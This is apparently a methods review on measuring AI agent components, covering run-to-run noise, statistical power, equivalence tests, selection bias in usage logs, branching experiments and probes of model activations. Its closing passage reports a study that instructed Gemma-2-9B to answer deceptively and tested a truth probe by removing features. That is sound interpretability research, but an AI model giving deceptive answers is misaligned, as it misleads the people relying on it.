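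Larger effects are easy to distinguish from noise. In *SkillCorpus* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an agent was given access to a large library of skills. In one run of 87 tasks, it solved 19 that it had failed without the library and failed 2 that it had solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,500 trials. The paper is rightly more cautious about an ablation in which two weakened versions of the system scored 13.8% and 14.9%, a difference of one task. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) reports that a research assistant's harness raised accuracy on 199 questions by 48.7 points over the model alone, with an interval of 40.7 to 56.8. That difference is large enough to accept as real without repeated runs, although it measures the effect of the harness as a whole.

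*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) cautions that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't show how much a repeat would differ. The researchers therefore added reruns, which is good practice, but the caution is slightly too strong. Their paired interval already allows for ordinary luck, since the 65 changed tasks include lucky passes and unlucky failures. The interval does not allow for a disturbance that affects many tasks at once, such as a faulty server. A single pair of runs also can't show which of the 65 changes were due to luck.

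### How small a difference the test can detect

The memory may still help, even with a p-value of 0.62. If it raised the true score by 1 point, a test like the team's would reach significance only about one time in ten. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. That requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.5 points here.

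Liu and Han made the same calculation for two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 45 hardest and 445 others. The first two rows below show their results.

| Tasks | Tasks that change between arms | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14% | None at this rate of change |
| 445 | 14% | About 5 points |
| 500 (the team) | 13% | About 4.5 points |
| About 10,000 | 13% | 1 point |

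When two systems are compared on 45 tasks, their outcomes differ on only about 6. If the same system wins all 6, a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03, but with 5 out of 5, p is 0.06. Even a true difference of 13 points reaches significance only about half the time. Many papers test agents on a few dozen tasks, so when they report no significant difference, that is very weak evidence that the agents perform equally well.

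Running each task several times also helps, up to a point. Miller gives the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power as

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n]

K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per task in the two arms, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances from rerunning a task. ω² is the variance of the true effect across tasks, which reruns can't reduce. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from 1 run to 10 lowers δ from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

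In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) found that in paired comparisons, rerunning usually caused more variation than the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over repeated runs together reduced the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for an agent with the median run-to-run variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per arm and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Running both arms once costs the team $760, so 36 runs of each would cost about $27,000. The result would still apply only to these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out variation from the choice of tasks. Few teams would pay $27,000 to learn whether a memory adds one point, so most would have to report that they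 don't know.

### Swapping the harness

In an October 2026 study, Liu and Han used reruns to test the popular belief that a better harness raises an agent's score. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent without internet access. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long prompts, file-editing tools and automatic summaries of long histories, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hard tasks, and four also attempted the other 445. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness and five models in all three.

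On the hard tasks, rerunning an unchanged agent changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. If each harness had its own strengths, a harness that was the only one to solve a task should tend to be the only one again in a rerun. For two Qwen models, there were 12 cases where exactly one of two harnesses solved a task in each of two rounds of runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in the other 7.

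The 45 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. With the model HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by 11 points in the first run, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +22.2. Because the interval includes zero, this result doesn't establish a difference, but a lead of 22 points is also within the interval. In the second run, both harnesses passed 24 tasks.

To claim that an effect is small, an evaluator needs the kind of test that was missing for GauntletScore, in which the whole interval has to lie within a chosen margin. This is called an equivalence test. It normally uses a 90% interval, because it amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. The following are the differences on the larger set of tasks, in points, with 90% intervals:

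| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

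Eight of the twelve intervals lie within 5 points of zero, and two of those lie within 2. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points (−0.9 to +1.2), which is good evidence that neither is much better in general. These results don't rule out small differences, and Claude Code may well have a small lead with Claude Opus 5.5. Liu and Han originally set the margin at 10 points and tightened it to 5 after these runs. Fixing a margin in advance is better, but this change made their claim harder to support.

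The team's 90% interval runs from −1.7 to +3.7 points. If the team had chosen a 5-point margin beforehand, it could say that the memory changes the score by less than 5 points either way. A 3-point margin would be too narrow for such a claim because the interval extends past +3.

The clearest exception in the study is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 attempts, the model's response hit OpenCode's length limit, which ended the attempt, and 33 of the 34 failed. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens. The length limit is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gap. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076), and adding Claude Code's prompt to continue made no detectable difference.

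With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. OpenCode passed 27 tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20. This lead is less certain because it is the largest of 21 differences, it rests on only 45 tasks, and OpenCode led by less than 2 points on the other 445. Still, the two exceptions are consistent with MedicalHarness, where the effect of a harness also depended on the model.

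Results for the same model also show that a single run can mislead. In the first run on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points (p = 0.008). This difference remained significant after a correction for testing three pairs, but not when Liu and Han combined the two runs. Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these tests, reanalyses a public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not significant after correction.

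The choice of harness had a much clearer effect on cost for some models. On the hard tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

### Lost tasks and harm

The 30 tasks that the team's memory "lost" don't by themselves show that it made those tasks harder. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) attributes similar losses to skills. It compares agents with and without skill libraries in 18 combinations of library, agent and benchmark, and counts 553 gains and 324 losses. Three of the 18 net improvements remained significant after correction, all of them gains of 11 to 12 points with one agent on one benchmark. But the paper's main argument concerns the losses, and Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, so some of those losses may be run-to-run variation.

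Even when a component does nothing, there can be losses, meaning tasks the agent passes without the component and fails with it. If the agent passes a task with probability μ in both arms and the runs are independent, the probability of a loss is μ(1 − μ), or 25% when μ is 0.5. The probability of a gain is the same. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 120 of the team's tasks, and always passed or always failed each of the rest, two identical arms would produce an average of 30 gains and 30 losses.

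Repeating the runs and counting the tasks with a lower average doesn't solve the problem. Zhang works through an example in which both arms pass every task with probability 0.5, and each arm runs three times. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The arms therefore tie with probability

(1 + 9 + 9 + 1)/64 = 20/64

The remaining 44/64 splits equally between the two arms, so a component that has no effect will appear to make 22/64, or 34%, of tasks worse. Testing more tasks would only bring the observed share closer to 34%. With ten runs per arm, that share would rise to 41% because ties would be rarer.

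Some of the losses that Tank and Nama counted are probably real. Their libraries lost 6.9% of tasks on SpreadsheetBench. When Liu and Han reran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a related set of spreadsheet tasks, 3.8 to 5.8% of outcomes changed, and only about half of those changes would count as losses. But Tank and Nama used other models, whose outcomes may vary more between runs.

They also treat several libraries losing the same task as evidence of harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the libraries for an agent are compared with the same no-skill run. If that run got lucky on a task the agent passes half the time, there is a 50% chance that at least two of three libraries that have no effect will fail the task and appear to have done harm.

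Zhang suggests calculating an interval for a component's effect on each task, wide enough to allow for the number of tasks, and reporting how many tasks are confidently worse and how many are possibly worse. With few runs, hardly any tasks will count as confidently worse. Even three passes without the component and three failures with it give only p = 0.10 for a single task.

The team could instead rerun its 30 lost tasks ten times in each arm, for about $460. It should leave the original runs out of the new average, as the SkillsBench audit did when it checked apparent losses. If the memory does no harm on these tasks overall, the two arms should now pass them about equally often.

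## What logs of component use can and cannot show

Reruns cost money, but the team already has the log of its run with memory on. The log lists every component activation, meaning each time a component comes into use, or "fires", during a run, such as when the memory returns a note. The team's memory fired on 200 tasks, and the agent passed 160 of them, or 80%. It passed 180 of the other 300, or 60%. This 20-point gap does not by itself show that the memory adds 20 points whenever the agent uses it.

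The 20-point difference is statistically significant, with a standard error of 4 points and a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 points, but the memory did not produce it.

### The agent decides when to use it

The agent sorted the tasks into these two groups itself, through its own searches. A memory returns a note when a new task resembles an earlier one, and tasks that resemble others may well be of a common, easier kind. The no-memory arm attempted all 500 tasks, so the team can use it to see how hard each group is:

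| Tasks | Passed with memory | Passed without memory | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 where the memory fired | 160 (80%) | 164 (82%) | −2 points |
| 300 where it did not | 180 (60%) | 171 (57%) | +3 points |
| All 500 | 340 (68%) | 335 (67%) | +1 point |

Even without a memory, the agent does 25 points better on the first group. The lift in the log combines that gap with the two paired differences:

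20 = 25 + (−2) − 3

The log gives only the left-hand side. The effect over all tasks weights each paired difference by the size of its group:

(200/500) × (−2) + (300/500) × 3 = 1.0

Selection can also make a component look worse than it is. If the agent consulted its memory only when it was stuck, it would use the memory on the hardest tasks, and a helpful memory would look harmful. No standard correction exists, because the size and direction of the error depend on what prompts the agent to consult its memory.

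The two paired differences are also uncertain. Suppose that switching the memory on gained 13 of the 200 tasks and lost 17, and gained 22 of the other 300 and lost 13. The paired 95% intervals are then −7.4 to +3.4 points for the 200 tasks and −0.9 to +6.9 points for the 300. The team can't conclude that the memory hurts performance on the tasks where it fires, but it can conclude that the 20 points do not measure how much the memory helps.

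### Skill Following

*Skill Following* (Cho and Park, September 2026) made this check on 17 models. The models attempted short programming problems from a benchmark called MBPP+, in three samples of 80 tasks, with access to a library of nine skills. A model could search the library up to three times per task, and each search added the full text of the three best matches to its context. Each model also attempted every task with the search tool removed from its prompt but the task prompt, random seed and sampling settings unchanged.

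Cho and Park then compared two measures. One is the lift from the log, which is the pass rate on tasks where a search returned a skill minus the pass rate on the rest. The other, which they call the retrieval-invoked actual-use effect, is the paired difference between the two runs on the tasks where a search returned a skill. For the team's memory these would be +20 and −2. Some of the study's results, in points:

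| Model and tasks | Lift from the log | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, MBPP+, first sample | +31.6 | −9.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, MBPP+, first sample | +6.2 | −15.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, MBPP+, second sample | +16.2 | −15.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-lite, MBPP+, third sample | +4.4 | −22.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 | +14.2 | −39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, HumanEval+ | −7.0 | +15.5 |

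On each of four sets of coding tasks, 13 models searched often enough for a comparison. The log comparison and the paired difference had opposite signs in 17 of these 52 cases. The log comparison is unreliable in both directions, since it made the skills look helpful in 10 cases where the paired difference was negative and harmful in 7 where it was positive.

The DeepSeek case looks the most striking but is one of the weakest. Cho and Park's published counts imply that its lift compares 77 tasks with 3, although they also give a retrieval rate of 100% for that sample, which would leave no comparison group. If the agent had passed one more of those 3 tasks, the lift would have been −1.7 instead of +31.6. The paired loss has much better support. Over the three samples, DeepSeek gained 8 tasks and lost 45 where a search returned a skill, and Gemini gained 5 and lost 40.

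The cause of the losses is less clear. Cho and Park also tested replacements for the skills. DeepSeek's paired difference was −15.9 points with the real skills, −10.2 with filler text, −15.1 with irrelevant skills and −9.1 with deliberately misleading ones. Bad advice in the real skills is unlikely to be the cause, because the deliberately misleading skills did no more damage. The conditions used partly different tasks, so the smaller differences between them mean little.

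Llama's result also suggests that the skills' content did not cause the loss. It lost a net 39 of the 99 mathematics problems on which a search returned a skill. Its overall loss was 42.1 points, apparently over 240 problems, which implies a net loss of 62 problems, or 44 points, on the other 141, where it had no skill to read. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill on a mathematics problem, yet it lost 65.8 points when the search tool was in its prompt.

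### Available, retrieved, loaded, followed, useful

A sentence such as "the agent used the skill" can refer to several different events. Zhang separates five levels at which evaluators measure, which come to roughly this:

| A component is | when | An evaluator can find out from |
|---|---|---|
| available | the agent can see or call it | the prompt and the list of tools |
| retrieved | a search returns it as a match | the search record |
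| loaded | its full text enters the model's context | the text sent to the model |
| followed | the agent's later actions depend on it | a judgement of the transcript |
| useful | the agent does better than it would have without it | a comparison with other runs |

Agents often don't use the components available to them. In MedicalHarness, three of the harnesses offered skill tools in every episode, but Wang and colleagues found no calls to them in any of the 321 episodes per model. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) studies programs that rewrite skills to improve them. In one test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was shown only a skill's name and description and had to open the rest itself. On the τ³-bench benchmark, it opened neither the original skill nor a rewritten one (0 of 75 episodes). The rewriting programs had left the descriptions unchanged, and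 whether an agent loads a skill depends largely on its description. In most of the paper's other runs, the whole skill was in the prompt from the start, so users whose agents never open the skill would not get any gain measured in those runs.

The problem grows when a job needs several skills. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), a plan for 20,400 trials on how reliably coding agents load relevant skills, gives an example. If a job needs four skills and the agent loads each independently with probability 0.6, it loads all four in only 13% of runs.

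A close match between a skill and a task is weak evidence that the skill will help. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compares 513 pairs of runs with skills enabled and disabled. Enabling them improved the result in 13.5% of pairs, spoiled a correct result in 8.4% and had no clear effect in 78.2%. Some of those changes will be ordinary run-to-run variation. But the skills in the harmful cases matched their tasks about as closely as those in the helpful cases, so the two could not have been distinguished by matching score. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) explains that a retriever is designed to find skills that fit the task, but whether a skill is worth loading depends on how well the agent would do without it.

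Whether an agent followed a skill is partly a matter of opinion. Cho and Park searched DeepSeek's answers for names or code patterns from the retrieved skills and found them in 15% to 19% of cases, depending on the sample. A language model that read the same kind of record judged that 89 of 233 runs, or 38%, used the skill appropriately. DeepSeek's paired difference was −2.2 points in those 89 runs and −20.9 in the 129 where the judge saw no clear use of the skill. The selection problem applies here too, because the agent decided which skills to follow and may have followed them on tasks that it was going to pass anyway. The gap therefore doesn't show that agents would lose less if they followed skills more closely.

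An agent can follow a skill and succeed without the skill having helped. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks that an agent passes 80% of the time with a skill. If the agent passes the first task 80% of the time without the skill and the second 40%, the skill adds nothing on the first and 40 percentage points on the second. Logs of runs with the skill would not show this difference.

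An agent's decision to use a skill is also weak evidence that the skill helps. When Xu and colleagues let agents decide whether to use a skill, the agents chose it for more than 91% of tasks in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it for 44.4% of spreadsheet tasks. The success rate there was 46.5% without the skill, 61.4% with the skill always on, and 49.4% when the agent decided. Using the skill on the same number of tasks picked at random would have given about 53%.

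A component can also change the result without being invoked. Tank and Nama classified 81 tasks on financial documents that agents passed without skills and failed with them. In 14 of these, the agent never opened a skill, and they attribute the failure to the skill descriptions in the prompt. Some of the 14 failures may be due to chance, as with the other failures they classified, but Qwen2.5-7B's 65.8-point difference is too large for chance to explain.

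### Why pairing does not isolate use

The paired difference removes one kind of selection, because it compares each task with itself. Zhang replies, in the review of tool and skill evaluations cited earlier, that a second kind remains. Whether a run uses a component depends on both the task and how that run is going.

Write Y₁ for the outcome of the run with memory on task x, and Y₀ for the outcome of the run without it. As before, μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are the expected outcomes over many runs. Adding and subtracting them gives

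Y₁ − Y₀ = [μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)] + [Y₁ − μ₁(x)] − [Y₀ − μ₀(x)]

This equation holds for every pair of runs. The paired measure averages the left-hand side over the tasks where the memory fired, so it equals the sum of the three brackets, averaged over the same tasks.

The first bracket is the effect of having the memory available, weighted toward tasks where it tends to fire. The second is the luck of the memory run, which averages zero over all runs but not necessarily over the runs in which the memory fired. Suppose a library contains a skill for writing up a finished bug fix, and the agent loads it only after its tests pass. Nearly every run that loads the skill will succeed, even though the skill did not contribute to the success. Runs that load a debugging skill after an early mistake would tend to fail more often, even if the skill helps. The third bracket is the luck of the control run, which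 averages zero if the two runs are independent.

Zhang shows how large the error can be with a coin. All tasks are alike, every run passes with probability 0.5 and the component is useless. It fires in exactly those runs that are going to pass. The runs in which it fires then pass 100% of the time, while independent control runs on the same tasks pass 50% of the time:

0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

The useless component appears to add 50 points on the tasks where it fires and subtract 50 points on the tasks where it doesn't, so the two cancel over the whole benchmark. If a single coin decided both runs, the control run would pass whenever the component fired, and the result would be 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The measure therefore depends on how the evaluator links the randomness of the two arms, which has nothing to do with the component.

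Cho and Park gave both arms the same random seed, but only one arm's prompt described the search tool, and the same random numbers can produce different text after a different prompt. Nobody knows how closely the two runs were linked, so the sizes of the second and third terms are unknown. Cho and Park say in their limitations that the measure is not an unbiased causal effect, but elsewhere they call it "unconfounded", which is too strong. The measure is still a good way to expose a misleading lift.

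The same caution applies to the team's −2 points. If its agent tends to search the memory after a failed attempt, the second term might be −5 points, and the first would then be +3. The team can remove the second term by running the memory arm again, for another $410. It would group the tasks by whether the memory fired in the old run, but use the outcomes from the new run. Luck in the new run doesn't depend on what happened in the old one, and this method correctly gives zero in the coin example.

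The remaining difference is still the effect of having the memory available on those tasks, including the effect of its instructions in the prompt and everything else that happens before a note arrives. The 3-point gain on tasks where the memory never fired might come from those instructions, from luck or from selection. An arm with the instructions but no notes would help separate these explanations.

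### Branching at the decision to load

To measure the effect of loading a note, the evaluator has to control whether the agent gets the note. The agent runs with its memory until it requests a note. The evaluator then saves the complete state: the conversation, files, running programs and remaining budget. Two runs continue from there, one with the note and one without. Everything up to the request is the same in both, so the agent's reasons for requesting the note can't bias the comparison.

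According to Zhang, such a test must show the agent the same descriptions of the memory in both branches, and researchers must report how they count the budget and how the agent continues. For example, if the agent in the branch without the note can ask for it again a moment later, the test measures the effect of a short delay.

Saving and restoring a whole environment is difficult. In a simpler design, the first time the agent asks for a note, the harness randomly either provides it or gives the agent nothing for the rest of the run, with equal probability. This design needs many runs. With 200 requests and a pass rate of 80%, the difference in pass rate between the two groups has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, so the team would reliably detect only an effect of about 16 points. With 2,000 requests, from ten runs of each task, it could detect an effect of about 5 points.

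Deleting the note from a recorded run is no substitute for running the branches, because it assumes that the later steps would have stayed the same. Zhang reviews a study by Gonuguntla that tested this assumption for a different change, switching to another model partway through a software task. The switch altered 61% to 94% of the later actions, only 3% of the recorded states remained valid, and predictions from the edited logs were wrong for every outcome that mattered to success. In one setup, more than 90% of branches diverged even when nothing had changed and the temperature was 0. A branching test therefore also needs pairs of identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance.

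Zhang found no study in the review that isolates the effect of loading a skill in this way and clearly explains how loading varies between runs. The closest was SkillApt, a method that learns from matched runs with and without a skill. It loaded a skill on 31.5% of tasks and was as accurate as an agent that always loaded the top search result (both 83.8%), so most of the loads it avoided apparently made no difference. But SkillApt uses only the question as input, so it can't show whether loading helps at a given point in a run.

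Deciding whether to deploy a component requires the comparison over all tasks, even with a good estimate of the component's effect at the moment of loading. Zhang cites work by Vasudev and colleagues on a critic, a component that interrupts an agent when it predicts failure. On recorded runs, the critic ranked failures above successes very accurately (0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When it was allowed to intervene, one model's success rate fell by 26 points and another's hardly changed.

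### What a firing rate can rule out

Logs are more useful for bounding a component's effect than for measuring it. Suppose a memory component has no effect on a run until it fires, and the arms with and without it share all their random events. Any run in which the memory never fires ends the same way in both arms, so if it fires in a share p of runs, the two scores can differ by at most p. If the runs are independent, the same bound applies to the true effect, but the observed difference can exceed it by chance.

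The team's memory fired on 40% of tasks, so under these assumptions it changed the score by at most 40 points. The agent passed 160 of the 200 tasks on which the memory fired and failed 40, so the memory can have turned at most 160 failures into passes and at most 40 passes into failures. Its effect therefore lies between −8 and +32 points, compared with a range of −32 to +68 based on the score alone. The narrower range is still far too wide to support a claim, but calculating it takes only the log and the task outcomes.

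The limit is much more useful for a component that rarely fires. In MedicalHarness, Wang and colleagues wanted to know what automatic summaries of long histories contribute. The harnesses made such summaries in only 2% to 5% of episodes, so switching them off could move the score by 5 points at most. Wang and colleagues then asked whether an ablation could detect even the largest possible effect. If every summary turned a failure into a success, the paired difference would be 1 in a share p of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so with n pairs the expected test statistic is

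z = p / √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(np/(1 − p))

Even if summaries worked perfectly every time, z would be 1.19 with 69 pairs and p = 0.02, and 2.25 with 96 pairs and p = 0.05. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, so the ablation could easily miss the effect, and a result of "no significant effect" was likely before it was run.

A component that rarely fires can still be useful. Wang and colleagues reduced the amount of text the model could receive at once, so that summaries became necessary. Without summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exceeded this limit in 67 of 72 browser episodes, and its score fell by 39 points. The firing rate depends on the test's tasks and settings, and would be different for longer tasks.

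The limit also fails when a component has effects before it fires. For Qwen2.5-7B in Skill Following, the score fell by 65.8 points even though p was zero. Before relying on the limit, an evaluator should check that the component adds nothing to the prompt until it fires, and doesn't change the list of tools.

The order of events in a log can also rule out an explanation for a change in score. Wang and colleagues tested a feature that reminds the agent to write its answer to a file. With GPT-OSS-120B in the Hermes harness, turning the feature on appeared to lower the score on 23 questions from 0.65 to 0.52. The transcripts showed that the agent filed four answers after a reminder and all four were wrong, so the reminders had changed no scores. The drop came from episodes that had gone differently before any reminder appeared.

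Logs can also show, without a control arm, that an agent uses a component reliably. Lee and colleagues admit a skill to their main experiments only if the agent loads it in all 60 of 60 trials. An agent that loaded the skill 95% of the time would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of passing, so passing is good evidence that the rate is above 95% for that task and prompt.

### Modules that run without reaching the output

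A log entry may show only that some code ran. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an open-source agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules with names from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind" and "global workspace". For each module, the study asked what it computes, what kind of computation that is, whether the result reaches the system's output and what side effects the module has. Language-model agents read the code and recorded line numbers as evidence.

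None of the 25 modules influences what the system does next. In 18 of them, the computed value never reaches any output. Four others affect only decoration, such as a label in front of the text. Of the other three, one discards its main computation, one computes seven results that nothing reads and then calls the language model, and one can report success for actions that never took place.

Counting activations in a log would miss the faults in two of these modules. One has a "broadcast" function that runs but does nothing. The global workspace module gave 200 different contents the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, because it never reads the contents. Counting activations would catch the fault in a third module, which is connected to four others but calls none of them, because those four never run.

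To check their reading of the code, the researchers also changed the modules' inputs or internal values and watched the output. For a module called the nine-state controller, altering the discarded computation left the output identical to the last bit. Any team can easily run the same kind of test. The team in the running example could replace a retrieved note with nonsense and check whether the text that reaches the model changes. If the text stays the same, the memory's search has no effect on what the model receives, however often the log shows it running. A change would show that the notes reach the model, but not whether they help.

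In the audit, a planning module solved 1 of 36 test tasks as shipped. After the researchers repaired four faults in how it was connected, it solved 23, and after a fifth repair it solved all 36. So a module that contributes nothing may still contain a sound method, and an ablation may find no effect because the module was connected incorrectly.

The numbers describe one system, which Chen and colleagues do not present as representative. Nobody measured how reliable the language-model auditors were, and the verdicts on most modules are based only on reading the code. Chen and colleagues tested just one module in a second system.

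They also found a module that affects the rest of the system even though nothing reads its results. Each time the "holographic memory" stores something, it resets the random number generator that all the other modules share, which changes their random choices. In a system that depends on those choices, removing the memory could change the score, and in an ablation table the change would look like an effect of remembering.

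## What a network's internal activations can and cannot show

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activations, and they often find patterns that correlate with success. Like the component use recorded in a harness log, these patterns can accompany success without contributing to it.

### Probes and features

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, which each of the model's layers updates in turn. These numbers are the model's internal activations. Laguna-XS.2, an open model, has 40 layers, each of which outputs 2,048 numbers per token.

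One common way to read them is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels, such as "passed" and "failed". It multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A linear probe scores a text with a weighted sum of the network's activations, using weights fitted to texts labeled for some property. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the score separates the labels on new texts, the activations contain information about the property.

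A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the whole list of activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a learned feature, and f is how strongly that feature fires on a given token. Many features fire on text about a recognisable subject, such as cooking.

### Early work on probes

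Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe on those. A probe can get random tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

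linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points

probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the second could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode grammar.

A selective probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction it had found, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words changed as follows:

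| Property | Probe accuracy | Intact BERT | Random directions deleted | Property deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech here, but not on where phrases start, although a probe could find both. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations (third row) matter, but this result is harder to interpret because deleting them removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

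The result for phrases also depends on the task. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered performance by 0.8 points, and deleting information about where they end lowered it by 1.5. Deleting random directions lowered it by less than half a point.

### Predicting whether an agent will succeed

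Researchers usually judge a predictor of failure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. Published predictors of agent failure often score 0.85 to 0.94, but *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can score this high without using any information from the run.

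In their example, an agent attempts two software bugs ten times each. It fixes the first nine times and the second once. A predictor gives every attempt at the first bug a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failure and a success, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong:

AUROC = (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.90

A predictor that reflects only how hard a bug is, and not how an attempt is going, has an AUROC of 0.5 among attempts at the same bug. In the large benchmarks that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.9% of the pairs compare different tasks or models, so the overall AUROC hardly reflects differences between runs of the same task.

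Linear probes were trained on the activations of two open models that had attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. Within the same task, using at most the first ten turns, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance level. Yet the same activations were enough to identify almost perfectly which code repository the agent was working on. For Laguna-XS.2, the data rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53. Signals in the agents' visible behaviour grew stronger later in a run, so later activations may be more informative too.

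In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published probe that predicts whether a model will answer a mathematics problem correctly. The probe scored 0.849 when comparing answers to different problems, but 0.496 when comparing answers to the same problem. Such a probe can help decide which problems should get more computation, but it can't show that the model had an internal sense of doing well.

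Some probes pass a stricter test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. Copies from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so their predictions relied on more than position.

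A missing correlation is also hard to interpret. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) looked for a way to choose examples for in-context learning, where the prompt includes a solved example of the task. They placed each of about 1,000 candidate examples in front of every test question and summarised the resulting activations with statistics such as their average size, spread and largest value. None of these statistics had a rank correlation with task performance stronger than 0.33, positive or negative.

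Osman and colleagues slightly overstate this result by describing it as no correlation. With 1,000 examples, a correlation of 0.33 is clearly distinguishable from zero, though too weak to be much use for choosing examples. The result also covers only simple summaries. Information about an example's quality might be present in another form, and Osman and colleagues suggest looking for it with sparse autoencoders.

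### From a probe to behaviour

A probe can be very accurate even when much of what it detects has little effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively, then removed 16 sparse-autoencoder features at a time. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that were close to that direction and also had a large estimated influence on the answer changed 12%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

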